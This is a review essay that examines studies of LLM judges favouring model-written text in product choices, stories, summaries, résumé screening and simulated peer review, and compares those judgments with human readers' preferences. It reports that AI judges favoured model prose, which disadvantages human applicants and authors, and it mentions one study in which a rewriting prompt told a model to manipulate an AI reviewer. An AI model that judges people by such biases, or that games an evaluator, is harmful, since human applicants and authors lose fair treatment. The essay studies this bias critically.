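Both descriptions are of the same product, so a judge that keeps choosing the one in model prose must either treat the prose as a sign of a better product or favour such prose for reasons unrelated to the task. Laurito and colleagues presume that the first would be a mistake, since a well-written advert doesn't make the product better. They use the human choices to check this presumption. If the style did carry useful information about the goods, the research assistants should have responded to it too, so the researchers consider the share of human choices that went to the model text a plausible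 upper limit on what real signs of quality can explain.

That upper limit holds only if the assistants were good at noticing quality. If they often guessed, as in the example above, real quality could explain more than their choices suggest.

How well style indicates quality also depends on the item. An abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing, so a clear abstract is some evidence of a clear paper. Laurito and colleagues made this point in 2024 and called their result for papers inconclusive, because models might write better abstracts. In the final version, they count all three experiments as evidence of bias. Their earlier view seems more reasonable for abstracts.

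In the product task, the judge has to choose even between identical products, so it might rate them equally and use the prose only to break the tie. Sellers who write their own text would still lose most of those ties, so even a weak preference could harm them in a market of near-identical goods. But the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would pass over a cheaper or better product because a person wrote its description.

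Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the bias could harm people. In the near term, companies may use models to sort through many offers and applications, and people would have to pay for a model's writing help to be considered fairly. The researchers call this a "gate tax", and it would fall hardest on those who can't afford it. In a more speculative scenario, AI agents trade on their own account using models that the public can't access, and gradually stop dealing with people.

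Laurito and colleagues argue that market competition may not eliminate this bias. Gary Becker showed that perfect competition should eliminate bias among employers, because those who pass over good workers lose money, but discrimination can persist in later economic models that allow for market frictions and imperfect reasoning. Laurito and colleagues leave open whether the judges are biased against human writing in general. The judges may instead be reacting to signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, which human texts can carry and model texts lack.

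### The exchange of letters

Two months after the study appeared, PNAS published a critical letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025). It accepted that the finding was important but questioned its interpretation. The judges were not told who had written each text, so they may have been responding to a familiar style rather than to AI authorship. The human texts may also have been less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them. And if models learn what effective communication looks like, their preference could reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. Yu added that it is unclear whether the remedy is to correct the bias or to give more people access to LLMs.

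In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) defended the quality of the human texts by arguing that sellers often hire professionals and that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. That is true in general, but it doesn't establish who wrote these 109 descriptions. The research assistants' preference for the sellers' texts over GPT-4's is better evidence of the texts' quality.

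In their reply, Kulveit and colleagues accept that the judges may be reacting to style rather than authorship, with a "halo effect" that makes whatever the text describes look better. They maintain that this is still faulty reasoning and harms people in the same way. But the concession narrows their claim to a bias against human prose rather than human beings, because a seller who has a model rewrite the listing gets the benefit.

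Their answer on efficiency is stronger. If the text is meant for people, its effectiveness depends on what people choose, and for products their choices contradicted the models' choices. If it is meant for other models, calling it effective only restates the finding that models are more easily persuaded by model text, which is the risk the study set out to investigate.

### Short stories

The remaining comparisons use kinds of writing that readers judge for the text itself. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared stories using scores instead of forced choices. They drew 100 human stories at random from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote another 100 in answer to different prompts from the same forum. A group of 115 volunteers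 gave 441 sets of ratings without knowing who had written the stories. One LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated every story. The volunteers and the judge both scored eleven qualities related to creativity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: model stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
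| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People rated the two sets about equally. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and both favoured the model stories. The judge scored the model stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities.

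Tutone and colleagues describe this as a strong bias, but a statistically significant difference is not necessarily a large one. Averaged over the eleven qualities, people rated model stories about 0.14 points higher than human stories, and the judge rated them about 0.40 points higher. For overall creativity, the gaps were almost identical, at 0.11 for people and 0.10 for the judge. However, the judge gave every model story the maximum 5 for creativity, so a scale with more room at the top might have shown a wider gap. The researchers also call the bias self-preference, but Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories, so any bias would be a shared preference for model text.

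The human comparison has a more serious weakness. Readers could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, while the models had translated their own. Anyone reading in Italian was therefore comparing model prose with model prose. Translation may have removed some of the human author's style, which could explain why people saw so little difference.

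The judge's scores for the human stories also matched readers' ratings poorly. Tutone and colleagues found a rank correlation (where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order) of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so close agreement would have been difficult even for a very good judge. The judge also saw each story without its prompt, so it had little basis for scoring "usefulness", which the researchers defined as how well the story fits the prompt.

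### Korean school essays

Model text can score higher without the judge being biased, and school essays are a likely example. In *From Intuition to Expertise*, Park and Han (2026) had three students of Korean language and literature read argumentative essays by schoolchildren and by four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The students scored 30 essays on a 100-point scale, using a rubric they had helped adapt from national writing standards. The model essays averaged about 72 points and the children's about 53. Spelling and level of formality accounted for about 45% of the gap.

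No LLM judge scored these essays, so the study doesn't show whether one would have widened the gap. But human readers put the model essays well ahead of the children's, so an LLM judge could do the same and still agree with them. Matching the writers' ages and abilities matters as much here as controlling for length.

The scoring was not fully blind. The students' main task was to work out which essays were AI-written, and they had already seen the answers for an earlier set. Their majority vote was correct for 27 of the 30 essays. The rubric also favoured human work by giving up to 20 points for creativity, which it defined partly as signs of a human writer. The model essays still scored higher, although the children's average is based on only six essays.

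Park and Han used LLMs only to detect AI text. The students' majority vote was right on 60% of the first set of 30 essays, before they had any guidance. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right on 97%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 90%. Models had written 24 of the 30 essays, so answering "AI" every time would have scored 80%. Even so, recent models can evidently detect signs of AI authorship that untrained readers miss. An LLM judge could therefore react to those signs even when no label names the author.

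### News and how-to summaries

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested whether judges' preference between human and model summaries depends on how much the two differ. They used news articles and how-to guides that came with human summaries of 95 to 105 words, and had five models write summaries of about 100 words. Nine small judges, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, made over 94,000 forced choices between the human and model summaries. A judge's preference counted only if it chose the same summary regardless of which came first.

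Fang and colleagues measured similarity by averaging four standard scores. Two, called ROUGE, measure how many of the human summary's words and word pairs reappear in the model's. The other two, called BLEU, measure how many of the model's words and short phrases come from the human summary. Ordinary model summaries scored below 0.55 out of 1. To get closer matches, they had two of the models create hybrid texts by rephrasing the human summaries while keeping many of the long phrases.

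All the judges except the smallest favoured model summaries more strongly as the overlap fell. This preference appeared even when a judge with 12 billion parameters read summaries by a model with only 1 billion. As the overlap rose, more verdicts depended on the order of the texts. The judge Mistral 7B, for example, chose the model summary in less than a quarter of cases once the overlap passed 0.5. Judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap.

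A preference based on either quality or style should grow stronger as two summaries diverge, because nearly identical summaries give a judge little to choose between. This pattern therefore doesn't show that the preference is a bias. Many of the closest matches were also rewrites of the human text, so they differed from the other summaries in how the models produced them as well as in overlap. No people judged these summaries, so the results can't be compared with human preferences.

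In contrast, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that its model judges preferred human summaries. It used five much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model summarised novels, research papers, news, academic talks and EU laws. The same models then ranked the five model summaries of each source alongside a human one, and the researchers excluded each judge's verdict on its own summary. The human summary beat each model's summary 70% to 95% of the time.

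Human readers also preferred the human summaries, which won 66% to 90% of the time when three people ranked each set without knowing who had written them. The readers came from a pool of 167, chosen from 787 applicants for how closely their scores matched those of experts. Both the readers and the judges rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source. The models did better on form, and the readers rated summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent than the human ones. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so a preference for longer text can't explain why they won.

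The judges favoured human text slightly more strongly than people did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges applied the criteria more uniformly than individual readers did, as in the guessing example, and don't treat the difference as a bias towards humans. If greater consistency can explain the judges' stronger preference here, it could also explain part of the gap in Laurito and colleagues' results for abstracts.

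The two summary studies found opposite preferences, but they differ in too many ways to show why. Fang and colleagues used small judges and asked them only to name the better summary. Liu and colleagues used leading models and asked them to score informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness as well as rank the summaries. Stronger judges may be better at checking a summary against its source, or the separate criteria may have made the judges focus less on style. Liu and colleagues' human summaries may also have been better. Running the small judges on those summaries, with and without the separate criteria, would help distinguish these explanations.

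## Simulated hiring and peer review

Researchers have also simulated higher-stakes decisions, such as who gets a job interview and whether a conference accepts a paper. Model-written résumés and papers did well in these simulations, though not always for the reason the researchers proposed. Results are more mixed for human papers that models rewrote.

### Résumés with new summaries

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before LLMs came into wide use. They changed only the executive summary, a short paragraph in which applicants introduce themselves. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, read the rest of each résumé and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's.

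Both summaries describe the same person, so Xu and colleagues treat a consistent preference for one summary as bias unless that summary is better written. But the judge saw only the two summaries and was told to pick the stronger candidate. One applicant's own summary mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4o's version lists a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and jobs as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook, all taken from the rest of the résumé. These facts are a good reason to think that GPT-4o's version describes a stronger candidate.

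The length limit applied only to the models. A quarter of the applicants' summaries had 32 words or fewer, and the shortest had three.

Xu and colleagues also ran a version that avoids most of these problems. They had the models revise the applicant's summary instead of writing a new one, and told them not to add or remove information. The resulting hybrid texts are closer to what applicants get when they ask a chatbot to polish a résumé.

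### Two measures of bias

Xu and colleagues took their two measures from research on algorithmic fairness. Statistical parity compares how often the judge chooses each kind of text:

parity gap = share of own summaries chosen − share of rival summaries chosen

The judge has to choose one summary from each pair, so if it picks its own in 91% of pairs, it picks the rival in 9%, a gap of 82 percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe gaps like this as the judge being "82% more likely" to choose its own text. That wording understates the difference, because the judge in this example is about ten times as likely to choose its own summary as the rival.

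A parity gap can arise simply because the model writes better summaries. Equal opportunity therefore looks only at texts that deserve to win:

equal opportunity gap = share of own summaries chosen when they are better − share of rival summaries chosen when they are better

Suppose human readers compare 100 pairs of summaries and prefer the model's in 60 and the applicant's in 40. The judge picks its own summary in 57 of the 60 and the applicant's in 10 of the 40. The equal opportunity gap is 95% − 25%, or 70 points. The parity gap is 74 points, because the judge picks its own summary in 87 pairs and the applicant's in 13. A judge that always agreed with the readers would have a parity gap of 20 points but an equal opportunity gap of zero.

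To apply the second measure, the researchers had to decide which summaries were better. They did this in two ways. One was a regression that adjusts for measurable features of the text, such as length, long words, tone, pronouns and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The adjusted preference for the judge's own text is a coefficient β, which they convert into a gap:

gap = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

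For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives 0.82. The regression therefore predicts that GPT-4o would choose its own summary 91% of the time even if both texts had the same measured features. The other method was to ask 18 people recruited online which summary in each pair was better.

### Results against human summaries

The table shows the gaps from the regression, in percentage points. A negative number means that the judge favoured the applicant's text.

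| Judge | Its own new summary | Its own revision of the applicant's summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The range of 67% to 82% that Xu and colleagues highlight covers the six larger models writing new summaries. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, from 2025, gave the range as 68% to 92%. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) gives the newer range and still calls the study a working paper.

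The gaps shrank, most of all for GPT-4o and Qwen, when the models had to keep the applicant's information. Extra facts in the new summaries probably explain part of the original result, since the regression captures them only roughly. The remaining gaps are large. With a gap of 49 points, GPT-4o would choose its own revision about three times out of four.

Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries even where people preferred the applicant's. This suggests that the models were not just responding to better writing. However, the people had a different task from the models. They could open the full résumé, and they chose the summary that represented it more effectively. A less faithful summary could still make the candidate look stronger.

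### Results against other models

Xu and colleagues had three of the judges each compare their own summaries with those of the other two models, to distinguish a preference for their own text from a shared preference for model text.

| Judge | Rival | Parity gap | Gap after regression | Gap after regression, revised summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 | +12 | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +16 | +9 |
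| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | +45 | +5 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | +2 | +6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | +2 | −3 | +33 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text throughout. GPT-4o had the largest gap against human summaries, at 82 points, yet it preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the models revised human summaries, GPT-4o preferred both rivals' versions to its own. If the 82-point gap came mainly from a preference for its own writing, we would expect GPT-4o to favour its own text over other models' text too. Most of the gap more likely reflects a shared preference for model text, extra information, or both.

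The human annotations provide even less evidence of self-preference here. When human choices were the standard of quality, none of the three judges showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. The estimate for Llama 3.3 70B against GPT-4o was +13 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −22 to +47.

A useful further test would have GPT-4o choose between DeepSeek's summary and the applicant's. If the gap stayed near 82 points, it would hardly matter whether GPT-4o itself had written the summary. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that which model wrote the application also mattered, independently of the candidate's quality.

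### The shortlisting simulation

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds for each. In every round they drew five candidates and entered each one twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the one the judge wrote. The judge chose four of the ten entries for interview. An unbiased judge would choose, on average, two entries with human-written summaries and two with its own.

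Candidates whose summaries were written by the judge model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. These figures are averages over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. If 60% is a relative increase, about 2.5 of the four shortlist places went to candidates with model summaries and 1.5 to those with human ones. But Xu and colleagues also use "more likely" for differences in percentage points, and a 60-point difference would mean 3.5 places for candidates with model summaries and 0.5 for those with human ones.

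The size of the advantage depends on several assumptions. Half of the entries use the same model as the employer and none use a different one, so the simulation can't show that applicants gain by matching the employer's model. Any good model might have helped as much. The judge sees only the summaries, so the extra facts in the model versions count in their favour, whereas a real screener would find the same facts further down both résumés. Each candidate also competes against a copy of themselves, so the entries differ only in their summaries, whereas differences in experience would decide many of the places among real applicants.

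### Remedies

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they told the judge to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models, which had shown little preference for their own text.

| Judge | Original gap | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
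|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well only for Llama. We can't tell from its effect whether the judges had been recognising their own writing, because the instruction also reminded them to look at quality.

The majority vote looks more effective, but much of its success is arithmetic. Suppose the two small models choose at random. They both vote for the judge's own summary 25% of the time, and they split 50% of the time, which leaves the decision to the judge. If GPT-4o picks its own summary in 91% of pairs, the panel picks it in about 70%:

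0.25 + 0.50 × 0.91 = 0.705

That is a gap of 41 points, half of GPT-4o's original gap. Two coin tosses would have achieved most of the improvement, but they would also have halved the judge's advantage over guessing when one summary really was better. Xu and colleagues measured the fall in bias but not whether the panel still picked good summaries, which an employer would also need to know.

### A simulated conference

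*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. It used 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and another 100 that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. The models searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote the paper. They predicted the results instead of running the experiments, which would have taken too long and needed better coding ability.

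DeepSeek-R1, which had also generated the ideas for the LLM papers, then played every role in the review. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, the authors replied, the reviewers scored it again, and an area chair added a final score. A paper needed an average of 6 to be accepted. In an earlier test on 100 real ICLR papers, half of them accepted, the simulated decision matched the real one 73.7% of the time.

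| | Human papers | LLM papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Scored higher than the paper on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

The score gap is only 0.28 points, but it has a large effect on acceptance because the two averages lie on either side of the threshold. With a threshold of 5 or 7, the same gap might have changed far fewer decisions.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the LLM papers report predicted results. Invented results can be as strong as the writer likes, while real experiments often give weak or messy ones. A reviewer that rewards strong findings could therefore prefer the LLM papers without any bias towards their style. Judged on scientific value, those papers would rank far lower because their findings are fictional.

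Li and colleagues asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study, to check the result. Two annotators judged each of 15 pairs without knowing who had written each paper. They chose the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the LLM paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties. The annotators read the same invented results as the LLM reviewer, so those results alone can't explain why the reviewer preferred the LLM papers.

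However, 56.7% of 30 verdicts is 17, against 10 for the LLM papers. Even if annotators had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers also chose the 15 pairs in which the LLM paper's lead was largest, which is where any reviewer's random errors in favour of LLM papers are most likely to be found. People often disagreed with the LLM reviewer where it favoured LLM papers most strongly, but the check doesn't show which of the 200 papers people would prefer overall.

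DeepSeek-R1 reviewed papers that DeepSeek-V3 had written from R1's ideas, so self-preference or same-family preference could have contributed to the LLM papers' lead. Neither is likely to be the main cause, because LLM papers also led when Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with other models on three of the ten topics. The lead was 0.18 points under GPT-4o and 0.35 under a small Gemini 2.5 model, compared with 0.26 under DeepSeek-R1.

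They also found that human papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation", whereas LLM papers with more such words scored higher. Li and colleagues suggest that the LLM papers framed these topics more positively. If so, LLM reviewers could disadvantage research that reports problems instead of solutions.

### Polishing human papers

The polishing test comes closer to isolating style. Li and colleagues had an LLM rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. With 40% polished, the mean score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This gain of 0.25 is almost as large as LLM papers' lead over human papers.

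The average was still below 6, so the typical paper would not have crossed the threshold, though some papers near it would have. The papers also started below the average for all 100 human papers. If the researchers chose them for their low scores, some of the increase would be due to chance, as may have happened in the email game.

In another part of the simulation, DeepSeek revised the 22 rejected LLM papers in response to their reviews, and DeepSeek-R1 raised their mean score by 0.30. Three other models, which had played no part in rejecting the papers, raised the scores by less: Qwen3 by 0.19, GPT-4o by 0.10 and Gemini not at all.

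Li and colleagues looked for stylistic features that might be raising the reviewer's scores. LLM papers were shorter and used more varied vocabulary and longer words, and papers with these features tended to score higher. The correlations were weak, with absolute values of 0.28 or less. Because they were calculated on human and LLM papers together, any feature more common in LLM papers would correlate with the score, even if it had no effect on it. Polishing shifted human papers towards most of these features, which fits their explanation but doesn't show which change affected the scores.

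Newer AI reviewers also gave higher scores to rewritten papers in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers using four prompts. Averaged over three reviewers, scores rose by 0.45 points out of 10. The test doesn't isolate the effect of polish, because some edits were more substantial and one prompt told the model to manipulate the AI reviewer.

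GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did after papers were rewritten, which the researchers consider consistent with self-preference. But only GPT models rewrote the papers, so Claude may raise its scores less for rewriting of any kind. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a Claude model to rewrite the same papers.

In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial rewriting by a model raised the overall LLM score for 36% of papers. Some of these increases may be due to chance, since the study found that LLM reviewers with simple prompts gave unstable scores. The study had no human reviews of the edited papers, so it could not show whether people would have accepted more of them.

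### Confident and hedged rewrites

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, changed one feature of style at a time. They used 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once to sound more confident and once to sound more cautious. The confident version replaced phrases such as "this suggests" with firmer ones, while the cautious version added words such as "may" and "appears". Six models then scored the original and both rewrites from 1 to 10.

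| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Every reviewer scored the hedged version below both the original and the confident rewrite. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 preferred the confident rewrite to the original, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the original, and the other two showed no significant difference.

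The hedged rewrites also differed more from the originals, which had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 13.6 in the hedged rewrites and 0.8 in the confident ones. When the researchers added hedges to the confident rewrites, all three reviewers they tested gave lower scores. Removing the emphatic words affected only Claude's scores. The main effect is therefore a penalty for heavy hedging rather than a large reward for confidence.

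That penalty is a bias if hedging changes only the style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told Claude to preserve every claim and checked that the rewrites closely matched the originals. Yet "the method improves accuracy" and "the method may improve accuracy" are different claims, and a careful reviewer could reasonably value the second less. All six AI reviewers also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness and evidence. The higher marks for evidence, at least, are hard to justify, because the data were the same. No people reviewed the rewrites, so we don't know whether human reviewers would make the same mistake.

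Claude Opus 5 also wrote versions in styles typical of native and non-native English speakers. The reviewers' overall scores hardly differed, although four of the six rated the native version as slightly clearer. The native versions had more varied vocabulary, among other differences. If that alone raised an LLM reviewer's scores, as the correlations in *LLM-REVAL* might suggest, the native versions should have scored higher overall.

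### Why the results on rewriting differ

Li and colleagues found that a model's edits raised scores, but in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, two of the strongest reviewers gave lower scores to papers a model had edited. The kind of editing may partly explain the difference. An LLM asked to polish a paper can improve any of its phrasing. In the second study, Claude Opus 5 had narrow instructions, and about 80% of the sentences in its confident versions were identical to the originals. Those versions therefore contained much less new model prose than a fully polished paper would.

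The lack of appendix references may also have lowered the rewrites' scores. The researchers cut the appendices from all versions and prompted Claude to remove every reference to them from the rewrites, but the originals kept these references. A reviewer could therefore assume that a proof missing from an original was in the appendix, but would have no reason to assume this for a rewrite. This would help explain why Gemini gave the originals 5.29 but all four kinds of rewrite between 4.5 and 4.8. It would also mean that the study underestimates the benefit of confident wording. Repeating the comparison with the references left in would show whether their removal had this effect.

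The reviewers also differed. DeepSeek-R1 dates from 2025, and the six models in the later study are mostly newer. But age can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 gave higher scores after rewriting, and GPT-5.5 did so for confident versions. A preference for text from the same model family doesn't explain the results well either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the human originals to rewrites by another Claude model.

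A safer conclusion is that model editing can raise an LLM reviewer's score, but not reliably, since the effect depends on the edits and the reviewer. None of these peer-review studies compares a human draft, a polished version and a model-written paper all based on the same real results, so they can't show whether the hybrid advantage found in workplace emails extends to research papers.

### Evidence from real hiring and reviewing

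A simulation can show that a particular model, given a particular prompt, changes its verdict when the wording changes. How often this would alter a real decision depends on how an organisation uses the verdict. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, with the acceptance threshold set at 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Qwen3 VL also favoured confident papers, but its decision almost never changed at the same threshold because it gave nearly every paper a high score. An employer or conference that uses only the ranking, or has a person check borderline cases, would get different results.

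Real hiring data so far are more informative about human employers than about AI judges. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) used records from Freelancer, an online marketplace that introduced a cover-letter writing tool in April 2023. Of the eligible workers in the study, 64.6% used the tool at least once, and employers could not see who had used it. Access to the tool made letters fit the job description better, and some evidence suggested it also increased callbacks. So at least some of the benefit of model writing may come from giving readers what they want.

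There is more direct evidence from peer review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. They used vocabulary typical of LLMs to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and called a text LLM-assisted if the share was above 15%. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

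| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores to all papers, and seemed to raise the scores of LLM-assisted papers more. Sharma and colleagues estimated this additional increase at 0.376 points after adjusting for subject area. It resembled the bias found in the simulations, but disappeared when they accounted for paper quality, because LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general and more of the LLM-assisted papers were weak.

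An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose LLM-assisted reviews add 0.8 points to every weak paper and 0.1 to every strong one, whoever wrote them. If three quarters of LLM-assisted papers are weak, their average bonus is:

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.63

If only a quarter of the human papers are weak, theirs is:

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.28

The reviews appear to favour LLM-assisted papers by 0.35 points, although they treat equally good papers the same.

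This doesn't refute the simulations, because a person who uses a model to write a review may still choose the score. When Sharma and colleagues generated complete reviews with LLMs, the ratings were too close together to separate good papers from bad ones. People who used LLMs to help write their reviews evidently corrected much of this. The simulations are therefore a better guide to fully automated reviewing than to the mixture of human and AI work in these conferences, where human reviewers scored LLM-assisted papers about a point lower than others.

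*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why. More complex writing went with better peer-review outcomes among human-written manuscripts, but with worse outcomes among LLM-assisted ones. The researchers conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research, so reviewers can no longer treat complexity as a sign of quality. DeepSeek-R1 gave slightly higher scores to papers with harder prose, although human reviewers now have reason to score such papers lower.

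## What human readers prefer

When an AI judge prefers text that a model wrote or edited, the main way to check whether it is rewarding good writing is to ask human readers. Researchers have studied readers' preferences in advice, research abstracts, scientific passages and short stories. Readers often preferred the model's version, usually by a modest margin, but one prominent result in favour of edited text depends on readers who knew how each version was produced.

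### Advice from Reddit and from models

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI advice with highly rated advice from Reddit users. They took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a large forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they selected the highest-scoring comment and another from the 90th percentile of the thread, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a reply.

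The 161 raters worked as teachers, coaches or therapists, in human resources, or in similar jobs. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that the term may not technically apply. Each rater read two posts with four unlabelled replies, scored every reply on six statements (for example, that it was likely to be effective) and then ranked the four.

Raters preferred GPT-4o and GPT-5 to both kinds of Reddit comment on every statement and in the rankings. The models' lead grew when raters had to imagine the person following the advice for several months. This suggests that readers were not just enjoying a pleasant tone, although they only imagined the benefit and did not observe it. GPT-4o did slightly better than the more capable GPT-5 on almost every statement, so readers' preferences did not simply follow general ability.

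Raters were fairly good at spotting the model replies but preferred them anyway. Length is a more serious complication, because on 25 of the posts GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments 113. The models may also have seen some of these threads in training. To check, three of the researchers rated replies to 20 newer posts. GPT-4o still beat the top comment, but these raters were not independent of the study.

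### Advice that a model has edited

In a second study, the researchers had a model improve both the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's reply to each post. The model edited each text in two separate ways, either finding and filling gaps on its own or following the first group's suggestions about the one thing they would change. Another 49 raters with similar jobs ranked the four edited replies to each post.

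| Starting text | Editor | Place for overall effectiveness | Place for long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment | Model alone | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o reply | Model alone | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o reply | Model with raters' suggestions | 3 | 2 |
| Reddit comment | Model with raters' suggestions | 4 | 4 |

Unlike the email game, this design had a model revise model drafts as well as human ones. The revised human drafts ranked above the revised model drafts on one question and below them on the other, so starting from human text gave no clear advantage. The 49 raters produced only about 98 rankings for each question, so small differences in the order could be due to chance.

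The prompts called for minimal edits that kept the original voice. Working alone, the model still expanded the Reddit comments from 113 words to 317 on average. The versions based on raters' suggestions averaged only 120 words, because their prompt also limited the length. These versions ranked last, which could mean that the suggestions were unhelpful or just that raters liked longer comments.

The evidence that editing improved the Reddit comments is indirect, because the second group did not rate any unedited replies. The edited comments scored higher than the originals had in the first study, but the raters and the competing replies were different, so Kumar and colleagues warn against formally comparing the two studies.

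### Beating the person and beating the better partner

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

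A rewrite that improves on the human draft meets the first standard, but a hybrid advantage requires the second. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. Combining the two also tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. That pattern suggests edited Reddit comments should have done worse than GPT-4o's replies, but in the second advice study the two did about equally well after editing.

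The older results apply only loosely to AI-edited text. The experiments predate most of the models in this field, and few involved creating anything. In many, a person made the final decision with an AI's help, which is quite different from a model rewriting a person's draft.

### Research abstracts

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, directly compared human-written, AI-edited and AI-written abstracts. They used the original abstracts of 150 machine learning papers from before ChatGPT as the human versions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rewrote each abstract and separately wrote a new one from the rest of the paper.

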